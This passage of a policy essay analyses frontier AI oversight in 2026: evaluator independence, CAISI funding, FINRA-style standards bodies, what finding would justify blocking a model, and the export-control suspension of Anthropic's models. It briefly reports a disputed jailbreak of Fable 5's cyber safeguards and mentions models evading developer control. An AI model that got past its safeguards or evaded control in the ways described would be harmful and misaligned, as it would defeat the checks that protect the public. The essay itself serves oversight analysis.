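Boeing's delegated staff, whose salaries Boeing paid, are another warning. They worked under FAA supervision, which many private AI evaluators would not have.

### Licensing, ratings and random assignment

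Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to certify that they are independent, and perhaps to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment. Anthropic offers most of the other remedies as options for government to explore.

| Remedy | What it would do | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Set a minimum level of skill and independence | Developers could still choose the most lenient licence holder |
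| Public ratings | Show which evaluators reason carefully | Developers could ignore the ratings |
| Random assignment | Take the choice away from the developer | It needs several competent evaluators for each risk |
| Pooled funding | End an evaluator's dependence on one client | Whoever runs the fund gains influence |
| Cooling-off periods | Stop reviewers from moving straight to a company they reviewed | Fewer experts may want the job |

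Random assignment is the strongest remedy for evaluator shopping. In the example above, the harsh evaluator would no longer risk $8 million, because the developer would have no say in who did the next review. Anthropic suggests assigning only highly rated evaluators this way, and mainly in high-stakes cases.

There may not yet be enough evaluators for random assignment to work. METR lacks some of the expertise needed to test for chemical and biological risks, and if only two groups can do so properly, choosing between them at random changes little. Frequent reassignment would also waste what evaluators learn about a company, since METR's reviews of Anthropic drew on answers to earlier questions and on contacts with staff. An agency could reduce this loss by assigning each evaluator to a developer for a single term of about three years. The evaluator would then have time to learn how the company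 works, with no prospect of renewal.

Pooled funding should be affordable. A fund of $100 million a year, split equally among five developers, would cost each $20 million, a tiny share of a large developer's research budget. Deciding who controls the fund is harder. If the companies ran it, they could jointly cut off an evaluator they all found too strict.

Cooling-off periods address the conflict of interest that arises when a reviewer hopes to work for the developer under review. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the cost of a leading AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so such a reviewer has a strong reason to be lenient. But the Council on Foreign Relations article describes people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way as the scarcest resource of all, and barring reviewers from every AI company for several years would deter many good candidates.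 A shorter ban that covered only the companies a person had reviewed would deter fewer of them.

To license evaluators, someone must decide what makes one competent. Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois AI safety law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. A regulator could start with a separate licence for each of the four listed risks, because some groups already have a track record in biology or cyber operations.

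The framework also gives developers a reason to choose evaluators carefully, because hiring one that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest would count as a violation and could delay their next release.

### What the October draft left out

The October draft drops most of these protections. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but Hashim reports that they could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that auditors would inevitably compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

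Concern for their reputation may lead some developers to choose rigorous evaluators. Anthropic invited METR to criticise it when no law required this, and an opinion from an unknown evaluator would impress few customers or journalists. But compulsory evaluation exists mainly for developers that would not invite serious criticism. They would need only a registered evaluator, and under the draft almost anyone could register.

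The draft requires evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. This helps only if evaluators look hard enough to find the risk, and the requirement can make a timid evaluator less eager to look.

Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators under the draft, even after the science had matured. The draft would also displace state laws on third-party evaluation, so only Congress could fix the problem. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Companies normally ask Congress for less than they want, but evaluator standards put very little burden on Anthropic and its own framework had recommended them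 four months earlier, so omitting them was strange. Bullock's objection seems right to the extent that developers choose their evaluators on price and convenience, and the draft does almost nothing to stop them.

The largest companies are about to try a similar arrangement voluntarily. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord containing voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that independent audits are central to it. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

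People who already audit technology companies expect problems with auditing under the accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules for auditors, partly to protect those who work carefully from "being undercut by those who don't." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of auditing and could profit from rules that kept cheaper rivals out. But Bullock predicted the same price competition from the text of a bill, and these auditors have firsthand experience of the business.

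### Government testers and CAISI's budget

A government tester doesn't depend on developers for business. It can give every developer the same tests, which would make results easier to compare, and it can use classified intelligence about what foreign governments or terrorists are trying to do. Anthropic itself says that a government agency would ideally be able to do the whole evaluation, including judging a developer's safeguards and overall risk, and might eventually replace private evaluators.

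The obvious candidate to do the testing is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. It evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily before release, develops standards, assesses foreign models and works with other agencies and countries. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the two institutes had "materially improved the security of our systems". CAISI can therefore do useful work, but only when a company cooperates.

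CAISI is very small for the task. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, which at Thomas's rate would pay for 15 leading engineers and leave nothing for computing power. Sexton says that organisations across the political spectrum consider it understaffed, and he wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has called for the same amount.

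David Sacks objects to any such agency. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares it to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office that issues driving licences, and predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". He also says that China would not accept the same constraints.

Staffing would mostly determine whether models have to queue. Suppose five developers each release a major model every three months, giving the agency 20 to review a year. A team that spends 30 days on each can review 12 a year, so the agency would need two teams. If each team had ten specialists paid $1 million each, salaries alone would cost $20 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget. Even then, if three models arrived in the same week, one would have to wait. With CAISI's present budget, Sacks would probably be right about the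 queue. With $100 million, a small sum compared with what the developers spend, the agency could afford spare teams.

Government testers have a different conflict of interest, because they answer to the president. An administration could press them to clear a favoured company's model or to find fault with a rival's. Sexton warns that giving the executive branch direct control of releases would invite political interference, under this administration or a later one. Publishing the test methods and as many of the results as security allows would make this easier to spot. Private evaluators could also give an independent second opinion, so there is a case for keeping some even if CAISI grows.

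### OpenAI's proposal for tests without a veto

OpenAI published a framework in early June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

This deals with the queue, but if CAISI lacked the staff to finish on time, dangerous models would be released untested, and a Congress that wanted weaker rules could cut CAISI's budget. If a model instead had to stay off the market until its review was complete, developers would have a reason to want a well-funded reviewer, as drug companies do with the FDA.

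Tests without a veto could still be useful. An unfavourable government report would embarrass the developer, alert its customers and possibly become evidence in a later lawsuit. OpenAI also proposes private audits, a link to government purchasing and liability for severe harms with no blanket exemption. In a commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, doubts that these parts would work together soon. It points out that OpenAI describes the displacement of state laws far more fully than the tests, definitions and assessors meant to replace them. If Congress displaced the state laws first, which is the easier step, they would disappear before the federal rules could function.

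The Institute for Security and Technology also questions the plan to build a private market of assessors from scratch. It argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent. A market works best with many buyers and sellers, and an evaluator that lost one of five possible clients would lose a fifth of its market.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

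In summer 2026, Google, its AI chief Demis Hassabis and the US Treasury favoured a third arrangement, copied from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Firms have to join FINRA and pay for it. It writes rules with the force of law, examines its members and punishes violations. A member can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules. Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

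Thomas, who proposed the idea for AI in April, thinks such a body could hire experts and write rules faster than an ordinary agency. Congress could let a government regulator pay engineers $1 million a year, but in practice it does not write such laws. He also thinks a private body would be somewhat protected from politics, because the president could not dismiss its board as easily as an agency head. The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give such a body, and Thomas would have a federal agency approve all its rules.

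Google adopted the FINRA structure in a June white paper and called its version a FARO. On 14 July Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a Frontier AI Standards Body and told Axios he wanted it working before the end of the year. As the Council on Foreign Relations describes the plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States.

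A few days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator modeled on FINRA that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. Thomas argues that Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. Until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield such cooperation from antitrust claims, and federal agencies could limit their AI purchases to companies that followed the body's standards. In September, however, the administration chose the voluntary accord.

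The weak point in the Google plan is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Someone has to decide when the process works well enough to be made compulsory, and companies that dislike their results would have an incentive to say it doesn't. A law could set the date for compulsory testing in advance, for example two years after the body opens, and let Congress postpone it if the tests are poor.

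Critics mainly worry that the companies would control their own regulator. FINRA guards against this with a board of 12 public governors and only ten from the industry. Thomas would go further by requiring each new independent governor to win a majority of both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervising agency could impose its own. He also expects developers to want their rivals examined closely, since each rule costs some companies more than others.

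These protections may work less well in AI than in finance. FINRA regulates thousands of firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one of them. Five or six AI developers could easily reach an unspoken understanding to go easy on one another, and each would be a major source of the regulator's money and expertise. Thomas would reduce the dependence on members' money with a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. That is a good idea, but Google, one of the biggest sellers, would also be a member. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public governors might also acquire conflicts of interest over time, and the board could come to favour the industry despite its public majority.

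An industry testing body would also have to handle national security secrets, which FINRA's examiners do not. With early access to every frontier model, it would discover new ways to attack computer networks and become a prime target for foreign spies. Thomas notes that the SEC knows how to supervise an industry body but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge cyber or biological tests. He would rather move CAISI's testing staff out of NIST and build the supervisor around them. Foreign governments might also hesitate to accept safety judgments from a body funded by American companies.

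One way to limit the conflict of interest is to divide the funding by purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that only neutral funders, not AI companies, should pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies could then fund the shared testing equipment that every evaluator uses. This seems better than a single rule for all industry money, because a developer gains much less influence over the verdict by paying for a simulated network than by helping decide what counts as a pass.

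### Competing private regulators

Supporters of "regulatory markets" welcome the competition that Bullock fears. They want government to authorise several private regulators and let them compete for developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out one version, in which a developer could choose to join a private regulator that would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from some lawsuits over what its customers did with its models.

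Ball's strongest argument is that nobody yet knows how to regulate frontier AI well. A single agency would have to pick one approach and might stick with it for years, whereas competing private regulators could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would oversee the developer's whole company, including models it used only internally. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. Ball recognises the risk of a race to the bottom and says the scheme would include safeguards against it, with government overseeing the private regulators.

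Competition improves a product when buyers want quality and can recognise it. But a developer choosing a regulator may prefer a lax one, and the public cannot easily tell the difference. Suppose a strict regulator halves the chance of a catastrophe at the companies it oversees, from 1% a year to 0.5%. Over ten years, the strict regulator would have about a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one about 90%, so the two would usually look equally good, and the lax one would be cheaper.

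The protection from lawsuits makes this worse. Without it, a developer that neglected its safeguards would still risk claims from victims. If joining a lenient regulator let a developer escape some of those claims, the public could end up with weaker checks and less compensation. Ball's scheme is voluntary, so it would need to offer developers something, but an exemption from claims over misuse covers many of the cases that matter most, including attacks by customers using a model's biological or cyber abilities.

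Government could test the quality of private regulators by planting flaws in models, such as a safeguard that fails under an unusual kind of request. It could then withdraw the authorisation of any regulator that missed too many. The same check would work for evaluators under a licensing system. It would be most useful for cyber and biological safeguards, where testers know what a serious flaw looks like.

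## What finding would justify blocking a model

GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than human experts on a virology test, but that score alone would not have been enough for a regulator to decide whether to block the model. Even a full evaluation, which also covers safeguards and likely attackers, produces only an estimate of the risk. The law therefore has to specify what finding allows the regulator to act.

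### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under drug law the company loses, because it must show that its drug is safe. Under Anthropic's October draft the Commerce Department would lose, because it would have to show that the model is dangerous. Evidence about loss of control is usually inconclusive at present, so for that risk the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the trigger.

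The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. In most American civil cases, a judge has to decide whether a claim is more likely true than false. This standard is easy to misapply to rare disasters. A judge who is 80% sure that a model creates a 1% risk of a catastrophe should find that the risk exists. If the judge asked instead whether the catastrophe itself was more likely than not, the regulator could block a model only when the chance of disaster was above 50%.

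### The framework's four violations

The Advanced AI Framework avoids much of this difficulty, because three of its four violations require no proof that a model is dangerous.

| Violation | What the agency must show | What a developer might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Missing documents | The developer did not complete or publish a required system card, risk report or evaluation | Whether the law required the document |
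| Unsuitable evaluator | The evaluator was unqualified or not "sufficiently disinterested" | What counts as qualified |
| Too little time or access | The evaluator could not do a "high-integrity evaluation" | How much time and access is enough |
| Catastrophic risk | The risk assessment or the evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite safeguards | What counts as significant |

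Treating a lack of evaluator access as a violation shifts part of the burden to the developer. A company that kept evaluators away from its most worrying model could not argue that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous. The agency could forbid the company to deploy further models until it let the evaluators in.

The wording of the fourth violation has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic does not define "significant". Its definition of a catastrophic risk, a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to "significant death, injury, or damage", sets no numerical threshold either, although a footnote recommends following California's SB 53. Second, the violation covers models "as deployed", which fits a finished but unreleased model poorly. A legislature that wanted to stop such a model before release should add "or as the developer plans to deploy them".

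Anthropic also offers legislators an option it calls "cabined discretion", under which the agency could act only on these four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Suppose the developer and its evaluator both rate a model's biological risk as low, but the agency learns from an intelligence service that a terrorist group has found a reliable way around the safeguards. The agency could not block the model on that basis. It would have to wait for the next risk report or evaluation, and the developer may have chosen the evaluator.

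The agency would keep more freedom than the option suggests. Officials who distrusted a reassuring evaluation could decide that the evaluator had too little time, since nobody has defined how much is enough. This might save lives in the terrorist example, but a hostile official could use the same vagueness to harass a company. It would be better to let the agency order a second evaluation from an evaluator it chooses and act on the result. Outside experts would still judge the risk, but the developer would not choose them.

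### The October draft's trigger

The October draft uses a much narrower trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says, citing Politico, that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes the harm to people as "killing or injuring", without "seriously", which would be a lower bar.

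Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the threshold as coming directly from California law, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. The numbers do come from that law, but the October draft requires an "imminent" risk, while the framework's definition, which Anthropic describes as consistent with state law, requires a "material" one. A risk can be material without being imminent. California also uses its definition mainly to decide what developers must assess and report, so a high threshold there reduces those duties, while the same numbers in the October draft would limit the government's power to stop a model.

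The list of causes omits automated research, the last of the four listed risks, although Hashim credits the draft with addressing it elsewhere. It also omits chemical weapons, so a model that helped someone release nerve gas in a subway would not meet the trigger unless it had also escaped its developer's control or carried out a cyberattack.

The draft also weakens the role of the independent evaluator. Under the framework, an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk is itself a violation, but the draft, as Hashim describes it, requires Commerce to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator has said. A judge then decides every question "without deference", giving no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluator. Cimino accepts that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used" and says Anthropic is open to changing the thresholds.

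### Safety standards written by government

Neither document lets an agency specify in advance how safe a model must be. On 16 September, a month before the draft leaked, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate's leaders for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding and enforceable safety standards. The signatories range from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies. They also want compulsory independent evaluation before companies deploy models, including for internal use.

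They wrote while senators were negotiating a bill. Sources quoted in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow, and that the summer's incidents had shown the companies could not be trusted to set their own rules.

The letter does not propose a standard. One kind would limit risk directly, as aviation does. Under FAA guidance, a system failure that would destroy an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate this from the known failure rates of parts, but nobody has comparable data for AI models. Another kind would specify a test, for example that a team of experts must fail to break a model's biological safeguards in 500 hours of trying. A developer could run that test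 itself before release, but passing it would not show how much risk remained.

### One model under three tests

Suppose evaluators estimate that a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of contributing to a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 deaths a year. In most years nobody would die, and the chance of an attack within ten years would be about 10%.

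Under the framework, whether the agency could act might depend on the word evaluators used to describe a risk. If they called a 1% risk "significant", the agency could act. If they called the same risk "low", an agency without the power to assess risk itself might have to accept their description, even though it could calculate the expected deaths. METR has used such wording, describing the risks in several of Anthropic's reports as "very low" without giving a probability. A law could fix this by requiring evaluators to give a numerical range and by stating what probability counts as significant for a given number of deaths.

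Under the October draft, the model easily meets the requirements on size and cause. A biological attack that killed 10,000 people would cause 200 times the threshold of 50 deaths, and the evaluators have foreseen it. But a judge might not find the attack imminent, because the chance of one in the next month is only about 1 in 1,200. A second model might have a 90% chance of contributing next week to an attack that kills 60 people. Its expected toll is 54 deaths, and the danger is clearly imminent. The government could therefore block the second model but perhaps not the first, even though the first has almost twice the expected toll in its first year and remains just as dangerous the year after.

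A judge could read the draft more broadly, because "imminent" describes the risk, and the risk exists as soon as the model is on sale. A competing bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), supports this reading more clearly. Its July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a 1% annual risk that exists today is arguably present, no matter when the attack would occur. The accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no such definition, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake would argue for the narrower reading.

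Cimino compares the draft's procedure to how the government handles urgent dangers at work. The Occupational Safety and Health Act lets officials go to court over an imminent danger, which it defines as one likely to cause death or serious harm immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. But an inspector who finds a slower danger, such as asbestos dust, can still order the employer to fix it. The October draft has no ordinary route for blocking a model, so a severe but slow risk might fall outside the blocking power. Mowshowitz objects to the comparison for a different reason, that workplace dangers are ordinary in scale, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

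Even if the judge found the risk imminent, the draft would require the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. A sensible judge would do so anyway, since that harm is the reason for the case, but a statute that mentions only the harm of blocking invites a losing developer to appeal. The omitted harm is large in this case, because US agencies commonly value a life saved at more than $10 million when they assess regulations, which makes 100 expected deaths a year equivalent to a loss of over $1 billion.

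If a government standard prohibited models from creating more than a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an attack killing over 1,000 people, this model would exceed the limit tenfold. People would argue about the estimate, but they would not need to argue about whether the danger was imminent or significant. If the evaluators thought the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the expected toll would range from 10 to 500 deaths a year, and the standard would have to specify whether the best estimate or the high end of the range counts.

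All three tests must also account for what would happen without the model. If attackers could use other tools, and the annual chance of an attack would still be 0.8% after the government blocked the model, blocking it would prevent 20 expected deaths a year rather than 100. That is still a serious toll, but regulators would be wrong to attribute to a model the whole risk of every attack it might contribute to. They would also be wrong to clear ten similar models one by one because each adds little risk beyond that of the other nine.

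### Fixed triggers or adjustable standards

Supporters of fixed triggers say that companies need to know the rules before they spend billions of dollars on a model. This is a good argument for the first of the framework's violations, since a developer knows whether it has published its risk report, but a much weaker one for the October draft. No developer can measure how many people its model will kill, so the draft's figures of 50 people and $1 billion are less precise than they look, and a court would decide what "imminent" means only after a dispute had begun. Developers could more easily predict a standard that specified a test, even if an agency could change it every year.

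The argument about favouritism is stronger. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Just Security found it unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation linking the decision to the Department of War's earlier designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Hashim is scathing about the October draft but sees it as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". A fixed list would at least require officials to name a violation that a judge could check.

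But officials could still enforce a fixed list selectively, for example by pursuing one company over a late report and ignoring the same lapse at another. The framework's consistent-treatment option addresses this more directly, because it would forbid the agency from disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to its evaluations or its models' dangerous capabilities. That protection would work equally well with adjustable standards.

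The main argument for adjustable standards is that fixed rules go out of date. LawAI, commenting on plans for regulation in California, warned that a fixed threshold may eventually cover systems that have proved harmless, miss smaller models that have become dangerous, or both. It added that legislators tend to leave out ways of updating a law unless someone pushes for them. The October draft fits that warning because, according to Hashim, its ban on Commerce setting standards for evaluators extends to standards for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, told him that a law that displaces state rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time."

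Amodei's experience with the gaps in Anthropic's safety policy supports this criticism, since a statute's list of three causes could have similar gaps. The June framework expected the list of risks to change and suggested that an agency might keep the detailed guidance current, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

Adjustable standards can also become weaker. A future AI agency could raise the risk it tolerates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as easily as the FDA adopted its one-trial policy. Congress could prevent this by fixing the maximum acceptable risk in the statute and leaving the tests to the agency. It could also let the agency add causes of harm to those the law covers, but require a vote in Congress to remove one. This would keep some unnecessary rules in place, as LawAI fears, but that seems acceptable when the rules concern attacks that could kill thousands of people.

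The word "imminent" would still be useful for deciding how fast the government may act. An agency that believed an attack was days away should not have to wait for a second evaluation, but if it estimated a 1% annual risk of an attack, it could usually take several weeks to check the estimate and hear the developer's answer. If the check confirmed the estimate, the government should be able to block the model even though nobody could say when the attack would come.

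## How the US government restricted models in 2026 without a licensing law

On 12 June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models worldwide within hours. No statute defined what finding would justify such an order. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models that expressly disclaimed licensing.

### The executive order of 2 June

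Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in May Trump had abandoned a draft that set the period at 90 days.

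The scheme covers only cyber capabilities, one of the four listed risks. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the order sets no criteria for trusted partners, although these companies get the newest models first.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves every power departments already had under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

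### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and published the Advanced AI Framework the next day. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5 itself only to selected partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

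The restriction applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter did not specify the danger. David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, gave the fullest version of the government's case. As Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

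In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the letter before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

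Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company understood that the jailbreak was essentially a request for the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities.

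Both sides agreed that someone had bypassed a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much an attacker would gain. An independent evaluator could have investigated this by giving Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same task, but the procedure included no role for one.

The government had a reasonable argument for acting first. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and a partner that officials trusted had warned them. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents a fast and sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, because the government can stop the export and settle the technical dispute later. That argument is weaker if other models posed the same danger. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, so attackers could have switched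 to one of those.

### How using a model could count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could also have military uses. The controls cover information as well as goods. If an engineer in Seattle gives controlled designs to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, this can count as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export.

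BIS normally changes its rules by publishing the changes, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and privately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

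Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might regard as the export.

| Supposed export | Whom a ban would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who get past the safeguards | The letter restricted the models as a whole |
| Any use of the model | All foreign users | Using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export |

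Only the third reading clearly supports a ban as broad as the one Anthropic received. A ban based on the second would need evidence that the safeguards were too weak to keep foreigners from getting dangerous answers, and the two sides disputed that. A ban based on the first would have been the easiest to defend in court, but it would have done little about jailbreaks by customers and could have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the flaw.

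Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the problem with the third reading. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and BIS stated in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code.

The government could reply that access lets foreign rivals distil a model, as Anthropic had often warned, but that may not be enough to make access a deemed export. BIS does not apply the deemed-export rule to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

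The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses by a short list of countries, including China and Russia. It did not explain how such uses were relevant to a programmer in Canada or a hospital in France.

In January the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill suggests that existing law may not cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls its backing "novel and uncertain". Under the major questions doctrine, a court might also have asked whether Congress had clearly authorised such a large step.

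### The review open to Anthropic

Anthropic had few good ways to get such a ruling. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company could still have argued that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond what the statute allowed. Those claims are harder to prove than the usual complaint that an agency acted unreasonably or ignored the evidence.

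The export regulations also allow an internal appeal, but it goes to the under secretary who runs BIS, Kessler. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it, and Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". Anthropic could not get a quick review from an independent board, as those facing an emergency FAA suspension can.

On 23 June a customer, Legion Legaltech, sued in federal court in Washington and asked the court to reject the idea that using a model is an export. The company also argued that the order restricted "informational materials", which Congress has protected in the related law on economic sanctions.

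Anthropic negotiated with the government instead. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, saying safeguards were now good enough for certain organisations to use Mythos 5. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter and eight days after Legion Legaltech sued.

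### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited access to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned to release the model openly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. The administration approved a general release on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

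The government did not need to send OpenAI an export-control letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" that it could use if they did not follow the process in the June order. The scheme was still formally voluntary, but a developer that declined to take part had reason to fear suddenly losing its product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as "de facto involuntary licensing".

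A 12-day delay is short compared with an FDA review, but it could still hurt a developer in such a fast-moving industry, and OpenAI said that the reviews were not sustainable. The bigger problem was that developers could not know in advance what would satisfy the government, whereas a drug company knows which trials to run.

### The "supply chain risk" designation

The government's motives were especially hard to judge because it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, after a dispute over a contract for military use of Claude, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation, and the administration was still defending it in federal court in August, according to the Center for American Progress.

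The designation and the June letter had different legal bases, and the first does not prove that the second was retaliation. But senior officials did little to separate the two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the export controls by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. A judge hearing a challenge to the letter could have asked whether the security concern was genuine, which would also have helped the government if it had a good answer.

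### The SI Force and its deadlines

The administration completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for evaluation because Britain's AISI also tests American models.

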